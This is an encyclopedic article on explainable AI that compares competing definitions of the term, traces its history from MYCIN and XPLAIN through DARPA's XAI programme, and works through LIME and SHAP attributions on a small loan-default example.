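# Competing definitions of explainable AI: explanation tools, understandable design, and ethics and governance

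## One term, three definitions

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) usually refers to work on making the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Demand for it comes mainly from fields where software helps decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis or parole, and where people, sometimes including the engineers, cannot follow how the software reached its answer. There is broad agreement that such systems should come with explanations, but much less agreement on what the term covers. Many researchers use it for techniques that a developer applies to a finished system to find out what it is doing. Others think a system should be called explainable only if its builders made it understandable from the start. Still others use the term for a wider ethical, institutional and technical effort to make automated decisions accountable to the people they affect.

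*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of explanation tools for scientific models, still describes the field's two main terms, "interpretability" and "explainability", as not standardised or fixed.

### A refused loan

A lender might use a model to predict whether an applicant will fail to repay. A model is a mathematical rule that turns facts about a case, called inputs, into an answer, called the output. Here the output is the probability of default. The lender's engineers choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers, and then run a procedure called training, which adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit the records of past borrowers as closely as possible. The resulting rule predicts well, but people may not be able to understand it.

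Suppose the model uses only two facts: whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past, and whether the applicant carries high debt. Its predictions are these:

| | No high debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Missed payment | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 0.50. The model predicts a risk of 0.80 for an applicant with both problems, so the lender refuses the applicant.

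An applicant with neither problem has a risk of 0.10. A missed payment alone raises the risk by 0.10 and high debt alone raises it by 0.20, but the two together raise it by 0.70. The extra 0.40 comes from the combination, and it is not obvious which problem to attribute it to.

Anyone can read all of a four-number table, but here it stands in for a large model with hundreds of inputs and perhaps millions of adjustable numbers, whose inner workings nobody can read. Suppose that the applicant, the loan officer and even the engineers never see the table. They can only enter a case and get a number back, and with hundreds of inputs, they can't try every possible case.

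### The working vocabulary

A model in that condition is a black box. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts a model as a black box if it is "too complicated for any human to comprehend" or if a company keeps it secret. The two conditions need different remedies, because disclosure ends secrecy without reducing complexity. A lender could publish every number inside a large neural network (a model made of many layers of simple connected units), and the applicant would still not understand it. Opacity also depends on the audience. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that a model may be opaque to its developers, to domain experts, or to lay people, and that each group lacks something different. Even the four-cell table is readable only to someone who knows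 what a default probability is.

A post-hoc explanation leaves a black-box model unchanged and uses a separate procedure, run after training, to describe how the model behaves. Rudin describes the most common form as a second model that reproduces most of what the black box does. In her example, the black box predicts that people who are behind on their current debts are more likely to default on a new loan. Other procedures build no second model and look for the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the output. Many post-hoc methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, which is much of their appeal. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) notes that methods that do not depend on a model's internal structure also suit very complex models.

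The other response is to avoid black boxes. The builders of an inherently interpretable model limit its form so that its own workings can serve as the explanation. They might allow it only a handful of inputs, require that predicted risk never falls as debt rises, or write it as a short list of if-then rules. Rudin favours small models for tabular data partly because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. But she insists that "interpretable" has no all-purpose definition, since a limit that helps in one domain may be useless in another, and she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones.

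How far anyone can rely on a post-hoc explanation depends on its faithfulness, which Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022) define in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* as how well an explanation describes the underlying model. An explanation can match the model's answers without being faithful. For example, if nearly all the applicants with both problems lived in one district, the rule "refuse people from that district" would reproduce almost every refusal, although the model never receives an address. Rudin makes the same argument about race and predictions of reoffending. An inherently interpretable model avoids this difficulty because the explanation and the computation are the same.

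An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was unsound. Gilpin and colleagues mention a tool that marks the parts of a medical scan that mattered most to a cancer diagnosis, and it may mark the hospital's name printed on the image. In that case, the explanation accurately shows that the model is bad.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as the refusal of this applicant, while a global explanation covers how the model treats applicants in general. The two can differ even in the small table, where a missed payment adds 0.50 to the risk of someone with high debt but only 0.10 to the risk of someone without it. Any single figure for the effect of a missed payment will be wrong for at least one of these people.

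### Three definitions, side by side

Definitions of explainable AI (XAI) conflict even within one fairly narrow literature. Altukhi and Pradhan (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review*, reviewed 19 studies of XAI in education and found 15 different definitions.

Under the methods definition, XAI is a set of techniques that produce explanations of a model's behaviour, usually after training. In an example from Altukhi and Pradhan's list, Kar and colleagues (2023) define XAI as "the set of tools and techniques" that make a model's decision process more transparent.

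Under the design definition, an AI system is explainable only if its builders designed it so that people can follow how it reaches its outputs. The closest definition in the list, from Kobusingye and colleagues (2023), is "a type of AI that is designed to be more transparent and understandable". This is weaker, since a system can be made more transparent and still be impossible to follow. Critics of post-hoc explanation, led by Rudin, hold the stricter "only if" view.

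Under the governance definition, XAI is an ethical and institutional as well as technical effort to make automated decisions easier to understand and challenge. Embarak (2022), for example, describes XAI as "a movement, initiatives, and actions addressing AI transparency and trust".

Seven of the 15 definitions describe methods or techniques, and three of those are almost the same sentence. Four describe a kind of AI system or its development, two describe an ability that a machine has, one describes a field of research, and one (Embarak's) describes a movement. The sample is 19 papers about education, so it cannot show how common each usage is elsewhere. The meanings mix easily, though, since one of the seven definitions about methods gives accountability and ethics as the purpose of the methods.

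Papers that define XAI differently can cite the same source, which makes them appear to agree. Adadi and Berrada's much-cited survey, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018), refers in its abstract to a "research field". *Explainable deep learning in plant phenotyping* cites the survey for the view that XAI consists of tools, techniques and methods, while *Explainable online health information truthfulness in Consumer Health Search* cites it for the view that XAI is an ability of the AI system itself.

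### What the definitions disagree about

The three definitions disagree partly about what has to be explainable. Under the methods definition, it is the behaviour of whatever model the lender has. Under the design definition, it is the model itself, so a black box with a good explanation attached still fails. Under the governance definition, it is the decision, which also depends on things that even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model would leave out. One of these is the cut-off of 0.50, which a person at the lender chose. With a cut-off of 0.85, the same applicant with the same prediction would have received the loan.

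The definitions also differ over who is supposed to understand. Gilpin and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the system read its inputs, the owner wants to know that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. An explanation made for one of them may be useless to the others. In the loan case, an engineer might ask whether 0.80 is a fault. The applicant wants to know why the decision was made, whether it was fair, and what would have to change, as Zhong (2026) observes of a similar case in *GFGE*.

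Published definitions tend to blur the difference between the people who use a system and the people it affects. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) surveys 100 papers with user studies and counts the words in their definitions. In the definitions of XAI, "understand" occurs 15 times, "user" 13 times and "human" eight. The user of a credit model is the loan officer, while the applicant has different interests and usually much less access to the system.

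The three definitions also differ on what counts as success. Under the methods definition, a developer might be content with an explanation that is faithful or that helps to find faults. Under the design definition, people must be able to trace the model's own route to its output. Under the governance definition, success has to include the applicant's chance of getting a wrong decision changed. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021) argues that success depends on what the people concerned want in a given setting, and that the usual measures (whether users trust the system to the right degree and whether people perform better with it) capture only two of the many things they want.

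Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them is probably a bad way to judge it. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept a statement with the grammatical form of a reason even when it contains no information. In a satisfaction survey, people might therefore give quite high ratings to a letter that reads "we refused your application because it did not meet our lending criteria", even though it doesn't explain the refusal.

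Making this refusal explainable might require a tool that accurately reports how much each problem contributed to the 0.80. It might instead require a different model that the loan officer could work through on paper, or a procedure in which the applicant learns enough to object and somebody at the lender has to answer. A lender could provide any one of these without the others.

### "Explainable" and "interpretable"

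Authors disagree about whether XAI includes inherently interpretable models, which can mislead readers who read several papers on the subject.

The broad usage of "explainable AI" covers both models that are transparent by themselves and post-hoc techniques for those that are not. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) divide the field this way in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, as does *Responsible AI in Business*. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) makes the same division and calls the built-in kind "intrinsic XAI".

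In the narrow usage, XAI means only post-hoc explanation. Rudin uses "explainable" for the practice she attacks and "interpretable" for the alternative she recommends. Afroogh and colleagues adopt a similar split in their provisional glossary and take it further. They reason that if an explanation model were completely faithful to the model it explains, the original model would count as interpretable and would need no XAI. In their vocabulary, then, an XAI explanation is always either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This is a legitimate way to define the terms, but it makes part of their case against XAI true by definition. The narrow usage does have some basis in what researchers build. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes most XAI systems in the machine-learning literature as post-hoc to some degree.

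Many people treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, including seven of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025). Zhong finds the same usage in surveys and applied work, alongside two incompatible theories of how the terms relate. Some authors treat interpretability as the precondition for explainability, so that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that every explainable model is interpretable, but that an interpretable model may still fail to give a valid explanation.

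Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' survey is careful but somewhat inconsistent in its use of "explainability". They object to using "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, and they count transparent models as part of XAI. Yet they also tie "explainability" to techniques that convert a non-interpretable model into an explainable one, and say that interpretability comes from a model's design.

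The choice of definition can greatly affect an argument. Suppose the lender replaces its black-box model with a one-page scorecard that anyone can add up. Under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' definition, the lender has adopted explainable AI, while under Afroogh and colleagues' definition it no longer needs explainable AI. One consultant could then report that XAI solved the lender's problem and another that the lender solved it by abandoning XAI, even if they agree about every fact.

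## Programs that explained themselves, and the coining of the term, 1970s to 2021

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers rarely had to choose between explaining a finished system and building an understandable one. Many of the best-known AI programs of the time were expert systems, which stored specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Their explanations came from the same rules as their advice, so researchers who wanted better explanations had to change how they built the programs.

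### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University, advised physicians on treating infections with antibiotics. Under one of its rules, if a bacterium was round and tested negative on a gram stain, a laboratory dye test, there was "strongly suggestive evidence", scored as 0.8, that it was Neisseria. The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could settle the identity and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued through further rules or by prompting the physician. It recorded every goal and rule in a structure called the history tree.

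Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, the program displays the rule behind the question in English. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moves one level up the reasoning tree, to the rule that uses the family to work out the organism's identity. HOW moves down the tree. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program cites another rule and its score, and when asked the same about the gram stain, it prints "You said so".

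These answers were almost automatically faithful because MYCIN displayed the rules it was running. It could translate even newly added rules into English because every rule used components from a library of 60, each with an English template. Ordinary program code would have been much harder to translate.

WHY began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command that showed programmers the current rule in LISP, the programming language they used. The group noticed that an English version would also help a physician. Randy Davis then renamed the command WHY and added HOW and the history tree. The need for explanation soon affected other parts of the program. William Clancey worked on moving the procedure for choosing drugs out of LISP code and into rules, so that the explanation routines could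 reach it.

The group also wanted programs to explain themselves because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do on a program's advice, so they need to understand the advice well enough to accept that responsibility. A similar concern underlies the governance definition, although here the explanation goes to the physician rather than the patient. In the group's later survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

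### What a rule trace leaves out

Suppose the lender had a MYCIN-like program with the rule "if the applicant has missed a payment and has high debt, the risk is 0.80". An applicant who typed HOW would see that rule. It would accurately show how the program reached its answer, but not why the combination is so much riskier than either problem alone. The specialist who supplied the rule may have had a good reason for the figure, but the rule does not include it.

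Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, objected that the explanation systems of his day could replay a program's rules but not give the reasons behind them. He compared an expert system to a cook who follows a recipe and bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. A program can run without those reasons, so programmers leave them out.

His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is not much smaller than a poisonous one. An earlier version of the program produced explanations by translating its own code into English. If a physician asked how it dealt with calcium, it answered that a blood calcium level above 10 set a "factor of reduction" to 0.75. The answer left out the medical reason, which is that high calcium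 and digitalis can both make the same dangerous heart rhythm more likely. It also included steps used only for record-keeping, which were likely to confuse a physician.

In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure. Others asked why a recommendation made sense, such as temporarily cutting the dose before surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. Others did not understand what the program was asking them. A translation of the code could answer only the questions about calculation. The trials showed that users wanted more than a trace, though they were informal and Swartout did no formal analysis.

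Swartout's solution was to record the reasons while the program was being built. His program XPLAIN wrote the digitalis advisor using two separate bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts, for example that low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a life-threatening rhythm. The other contained general methods, such as checking for a condition that makes a drug's dangerous effects worse and giving less of the drug if the patient has it.

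XPLAIN broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller steps. When it reached the step of anticipating poisoning, it searched the medical facts for conditions that fitted the principle, found low potassium and high calcium, and wrote code to check for each. It kept the whole tree of decisions. A physician who later asked why the advisor had asked for a potassium level got the causal chain from potassium to fibrillation, followed by the reason for lowering the dose. If the physician then asked the same about calcium, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity.

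Writing down the reasons also exposed a mistake in the old advisor, which could have given a faithful trace of its steps even though the method was wrong. The program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as increasing patients' sensitivity to digitalis. Myxedema did not fit the principle, so Swartout's team returned to the medical literature and found that the disease slows the removal of the drug from the body, which calls for a different correction.

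Swartout also considered working out the reasons from a finished program. He saw the appeal, since this would work on programs written without explanation in mind, but he doubted that it would be easier. The analyser would need about as much medical knowledge as XPLAIN, and it would have to guess which of several possible reasons lay behind a piece of code. The difficulty is probably worse with a trained model than with the handwritten programs he was discussing, because no programmer chose the model's individual numbers and there may be no such reasons to recover.

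He did not insist on strict faithfulness, though. He suggested that a future system might tell "white lies", as teachers do, by first describing an older, simpler version of the method and then correcting it.

XPLAIN rebuilt major portions of the digitalis advisor but not all of it, and somebody still had to write out the facts and principles. Swartout and his colleagues developed the idea further in a framework called Explainable Expert Systems. As Core, Lane and colleagues (2006) summarise it in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, developers write a high-level store of facts and problem-solving strategies, and an automatic program writer turns it into the expert system. In this framework, "explainable" already described a way of building a system, as it does under the design definition.

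### The army game that introduced "XAI"

Core and colleagues, who include Michael van Lent, credit the term "explainable artificial intelligence" to a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. The system it describes was part of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to command a company of about 120 soldiers in city fighting.

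The trainee gave orders to platoons, and the game's AI broke each order into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building became two tasks, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and the AI divided the assault further by floor and room. It could be hard to see how an individual soldier's movements related to the original order. Trainees might feel that their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own mistakes.

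After a mission, the trainee could replay it, pause at any moment and click on a soldier to open a menu of five questions about the soldier's platoon. The questions covered the platoon's mission, mission status, division into squads, numbers and casualties, and ammunition. The soldier might answer the mission question by saying that the platoon was clearing a building in two steps, securing the perimeter and then assaulting. The system took the details for its answers from a log of thousands or tens of thousands of events, which the game recorded as it ran, and inserted them into ready-made English sentences.

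None of the five is a "why" question. Van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that a trainee could not find out why soldiers should secure the perimeter before the assault. The game's AI contained the order of the steps but no reason for it, the gap Swartout had described two decades earlier. Their preferred remedy resembled his. Developers would encode the basic principles of tactics, and a planning program would work out the soldiers' behaviour from them, so that the behaviour and its explanation came from the same source.

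Earlier versions had also let trainees ask about smaller groups of soldiers. The developers removed those questions, partly to keep trainees focused on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that departed from Army doctrine. The explanations had exposed a fault, as an engineer would want, but trainees lost access to them. Under the governance definition, that loss of access would count as a failure, however accurate the remaining answers were.

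There was also no evidence that the explanations helped anyone. In a 2003 Army evaluation of the game, 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none, but the results did not cover the explanation system.

Two years later, Core and colleagues complained that designers of such systems had not learned from the work on expert systems. For example, if a programmer has written a fixed sequence in which soldiers throw a grenade into a room before entering, no explanation system can find the reason for the grenade in the code. Core and colleagues couldn't rebuild everything as Swartout had, because other people had already designed the simulated soldiers. They could import goals and conditions where the simulation contained them. Otherwise, an expert had to write the missing reasons by hand. Explanation was already becoming a separate job from design,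 and if somebody changed the soldiers' behaviour without updating the explanation to match, the explanation would be false.

### DARPA's call of August 2016

Machine learning widened that separation. An expert system's trace consisted of rules that a person had written, but a trained neural network has no such rules to display. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began with this problem in its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. DARPA wrote that the older systems could produce traces but were expensive to build and worked poorly in the real world, while the newer ones worked better but were harder to explain.

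DARPA wanted explanations for an "end user" who relies on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to investigate or an operator testing an autonomous vehicle. In slides for prospective applicants, the programme's manager, David Gunning, listed six things such a user would ask: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. In the loan case, this user is the loan officer. The loan applicant could use some of the answers, but the list does not include whether the refusal was fair or how to contest it.

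The call offered three strategies as illustrations and left room for others:

- Deep explanation changes how engineers build or train a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or adds a part that generates explanations. A lender might try to train a network in which one unit responds to an applicant's repayment record.
- Interpretable models are of the inherently interpretable kind, such as rule lists or maps of causes, and one of them would replace the lender's black box.
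- Model induction is post-hoc explanation by a second, simpler model, which a procedure infers by experimenting with the lender's existing one.

DARPA also asserted an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning's slides illustrated it with a chart that placed neural networks and deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end and decision trees (models that reach an answer through a series of simple questions) at the opposite end. The chart was labelled "notional", meaning that the positions were illustrative, not measured. Three years later, Gunning and Aha wrote more cautiously in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that there "seems to be" such a tension, and again called the chart notional. The chart is therefore not evidence that a lender would lose accuracy by switching to a readable model. Critics of post-hoc explanation later disputed the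 trade-off itself.

The plan for judging explanations was more careful than the chart. The slides set out five kinds of measure, with the last as "extra credit":

| Measure | What evaluators would look for |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Whether users rate the explanation as clear and useful |
| Mental model | Whether users understand the system and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Whether users make better decisions with the explanation |
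| Trust | Whether users rely on the system when they should and not otherwise |
| Correctability | Whether users can find and correct the system's errors |

These measures can easily disagree, since a loan officer could be satisfied with every explanation and still approve the wrong people. Gunning and Aha describe an experiment that separates some of the possible causes of a good result. Some users would work with the new system and receive full, partial or no explanations, while others would use a conventional system that could not explain itself. Comparing the new system with and without explanations shows what the explanations contribute, and comparing it without explanations to the conventional system shows whether the new model itself is better or worse.

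The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations four decades earlier, records in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* that he was on the psychology team.

### What the programme found

DARPA's studies had about 12,700 participants by the end of the programme, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek's slides on its results. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, often online, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

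Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. Given Langer's finding about empty reasons, that preference is weak evidence of a benefit. Explanations improved task performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make people perform worse. For a loan officer, this suggests that an explanation is most useful for the occasional mistaken refusal, and that attaching a long one to every routine case might do harm. Turek gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how large these effects were.

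Some individual projects had more concrete results. Radiologists who saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm for detecting collapsed lungs could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. In DARPA's terms, they had formed a good mental model of the algorithm, but this does not show that they diagnosed patients any better. Another project dealt with "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail when a hidden trigger appears. People with an explanation tool detected these classifiers better than the automated systems of September 2020 did.

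Explanation techniques could also improve a model directly, without a human reading the explanations. Guided Zoom compared the parts of an image behind a prediction with the evidence the model had relied on in training, and used the comparison to correct mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

In work on self-driving cars, letting users give the system advice increased their trust significantly more than explanations alone. This is a little closer to the governance definition, because users can change what the system does as well as learn about it. The increase in trust does not show that the trust was deserved, though Turek reports that advice also improved safety.

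Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), one of the teams, concluded that developers need to tailor explanations closely to the situation where people will use them, which limits how far any of these results carry over. A lender may therefore learn very little about what would help a loan officer from a display that helps a radiologist.

### Did DARPA make XAI a field of post-hoc tools?

DARPA's call gives little support to one account of the field's later history, which holds that DARPA made post-hoc tools the main focus. Only model induction was post-hoc by definition, and DARPA described interpretable models as "inherently more explainable". Its example of an interpretable model, Bayesian Rule Lists, was partly the work of Rudin, later the leading critic of post-hoc explanation. Its example of model induction was LIME, a tool that other researchers had published earlier in 2016, so DARPA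 didn't start that line of work.

The teams it funded also took a mix of approaches. Gunning and Aha describe eleven projects, which can be roughly sorted by approach. Two (at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the University of Texas at Dallas) mainly built models with a readable structure, and three (at Charles River Analytics, Texas A&M and Rutgers) mainly explained models through a separate procedure. The other six combined the two approaches or fell between them. Carnegie Mellon's team, for instance, worked both on systems that were explainable from the start and on ways to explain existing black boxes.

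The account is more plausible as a claim about the ideas DARPA spread. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" to emphasise effective explanations, and it defined XAI as systems that can explain their rationale to a user. It also told developers to expect lower accuracy from models that people could read. Anyone who believed that had a good reason to keep the black box and add an explanation, and model induction offered a way to do so without retraining the model. The techniques in Turek's closing slides were mostly ways of explaining or correcting complex classifiers. DARPA probably made post-hoc explanation look like the practical choice, even though it funded the alternative. It is harder to say how much that swayed researchers outside the programme, since LIME and the demand for tools like it predated DARPA's funding.

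## Explanation as a set of tools for trained models, 2016 to 2022

In 2016 and 2017, while DARPA was setting up its programme, other researchers published three techniques that make up much of what the methods definition covers. LIME and SHAP are feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in an output. The third is the counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

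### The case for leaving the model alone

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they argue that an explanation method should work on any model. Such a method also works on future models and lets engineers compare very different models on the same terms.

This approach appeals to lenders because the model and its predictions stay the same, so they lose no accuracy. Software can also explain thousands of refusals without anyone writing out reasons by hand, which Swartout's approach required. On a laptop, LIME took under three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by Inception, a large image-recognition network from Google.

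Explanations can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained without many of the misleading words, was less accurate on the newsgroup messages (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the newsgroup test alone would have meant picking the worse model.

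### How LIME explains one prediction

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It fits a very simple model to the black box's behaviour around a single case:

1. The engineer describes the case in parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of an image. For the refused applicant, the parts are the missed payment and the high debt.
2. The software makes altered copies of the case by removing some of the parts at random, and runs the black box on each copy.
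3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. It looks for a number for each part, so that adding up the numbers for the parts present comes as near as possible to the black box's answers. Mistakes on the closest copies count most. These numbers are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the explanation

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

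where $f$ is the black box, $x$ is the case and $g$ is a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. The first term is the local misfit:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the same copy written as a list of which parts are present, and $\pi_x(z)$ is its weight. The second term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. In the experiments, it was a limit on how many parts an explanation could mention.

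Only four copies are possible in the loan example, with predicted risks of 0.80, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10. If all four count equally, the best fit gives 0.30 to the missed payment and 0.40 to high debt. These add up to 0.70, but the model predicts 0.80 for the applicant. The fit is also off by 0.10 for each of the other three copies.

Suppose the engineer narrows the neighbourhood, so that the applicant's own case and the two cases with one problem removed count far more than the case with neither. The contributions of the two problems then approach 0.50 and 0.60. These values fit the three nearby cases almost perfectly, but they imply that an applicant with neither problem has a risk of about −0.30, which is impossible. The error arises because a method that adds up separate contributions cannot represent the effect of the two problems in combination. The engineer chooses the width of the neighbourhood,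 and the applicant would never hear about it.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful simple explanation if the black box behaves in a complicated way even close to the case being explained. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the model and showing the result to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found several sources of uncertainty in the way LIME fits its explanations.

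Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on models they could read directly, each of which used at most ten inputs for any prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of the inputs that mattered. This is good evidence for models of that kind, but the same test can't be run on a real black box, because no one knows which of its inputs matter.

The researchers also tested whether LIME helps people notice a bad model. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, picked so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each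 photograph LIME highlighted, only three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

This is a large change, but no comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for some of it. A model's reliance on a patch of snow is also easy to see. A loan officer given two numbers would find it much harder to notice that a credit model treats two problems together as far worse than either alone.

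### SHAP and the Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's weights were guesswork and that its numbers need not add up to the prediction. Their alternative, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a game. SHAP treats the model's inputs as the players, and the gap between the prediction being explained and the average prediction as the payoff.

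SHAP starts from the average, as if nothing were known about the applicant. It then adds the applicant's facts one at a time and records how far each one moves the prediction. The order matters when facts interact, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is a group of inputs that are already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, it is always one half.

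Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out a prediction has all of these properties:

- Local accuracy: the shares and the starting value add up to the model's prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets a share of zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share doesn't fall.

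LIME's equal-weight figures for the applicant violate local accuracy because they add up to 0.70. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values when given a different set of weights, and they called this version Kernel SHAP. It estimates the shares from a sample of combinations because the number of combinations doubles with every extra input.

They then asked online workers to divide credit in two short stories. In one, three men answered five, four and no questions correctly, and the group won $5 because only the best score counted. The Shapley rule gives them $3, $2 and nothing. In the other, a patient's sickness score was lower with both a fever and a cough than with only one of them. The workers' answers matched SHAP much better than they matched rival methods. This suggests that the Shapley rule seems fair to people who already understand a simple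 model, but learning how an unfamiliar model works from its SHAP values is a harder test.

The proof also leaves open how to define $v(S)$. It shows that there is one correct set of shares once $v(S)$ is defined, but defining it requires a choice because most models can't run with an input left blank. SHAP handles a missing input by averaging the model's output over the values that other people have for it, so the explanation of one applicant's refusal depends on who else is in the data.

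### One refusal, two rankings

Suppose half of the lender's applicants have missed a payment, half have high debt, and the two problems occur independently. A quarter of applicants then fall into each cell of the loan table, and the average risk is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.80) ÷ 4 = 0.35.

Now suppose missed payments occur in 10% of applicants and high debt in 90%, again independently. The average risk is (0.09 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.20) + (0.81 × 0.30) + (0.09 × 0.80) = 0.326.

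The expected risk for somebody with a missed payment, when their debt is unknown, also depends on how common high debt is. If half of applicants have it, the figure is (0.5 × 0.20) + (0.5 × 0.80) = 0.50. If 90% have it, the figure is (0.1 × 0.20) + (0.9 × 0.80) = 0.74. The same method gives the rest of this table:

| Known facts about the applicant | Each problem in 50% of applicants | Missed payment in 10%, high debt in 90% |
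|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.326 |
| Missed payment | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| High debt | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each Shapley value is the average of two steps, one for each order. In the half-and-half population:

- Missed payment: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.35) + (0.80 − 0.55)] = 0.20
- High debt: ½ × [(0.55 − 0.35) + (0.80 − 0.50)] = 0.25

In the population where most people have high debt:

- Missed payment: ½ × [(0.74 − 0.326) + (0.80 − 0.35)] = 0.432
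- High debt: ½ × [(0.35 − 0.326) + (0.80 − 0.74)] = 0.042

The model, the applicant and the prediction of 0.80 are the same in both populations, but high debt matters more in the first, while in the second the missed payment is about ten times as important.

Both answers are correct. SHAP divides up the difference in predicted risk between this applicant and the average applicant. When nine in ten applicants have high debt, debt does little to explain why this one is riskier than the rest. If the lender instead compared the applicant with somebody who has neither problem, the shares would be 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.40 for the debt. An explanation that omits the comparison is incomplete, because readers cannot tell which question it answers.

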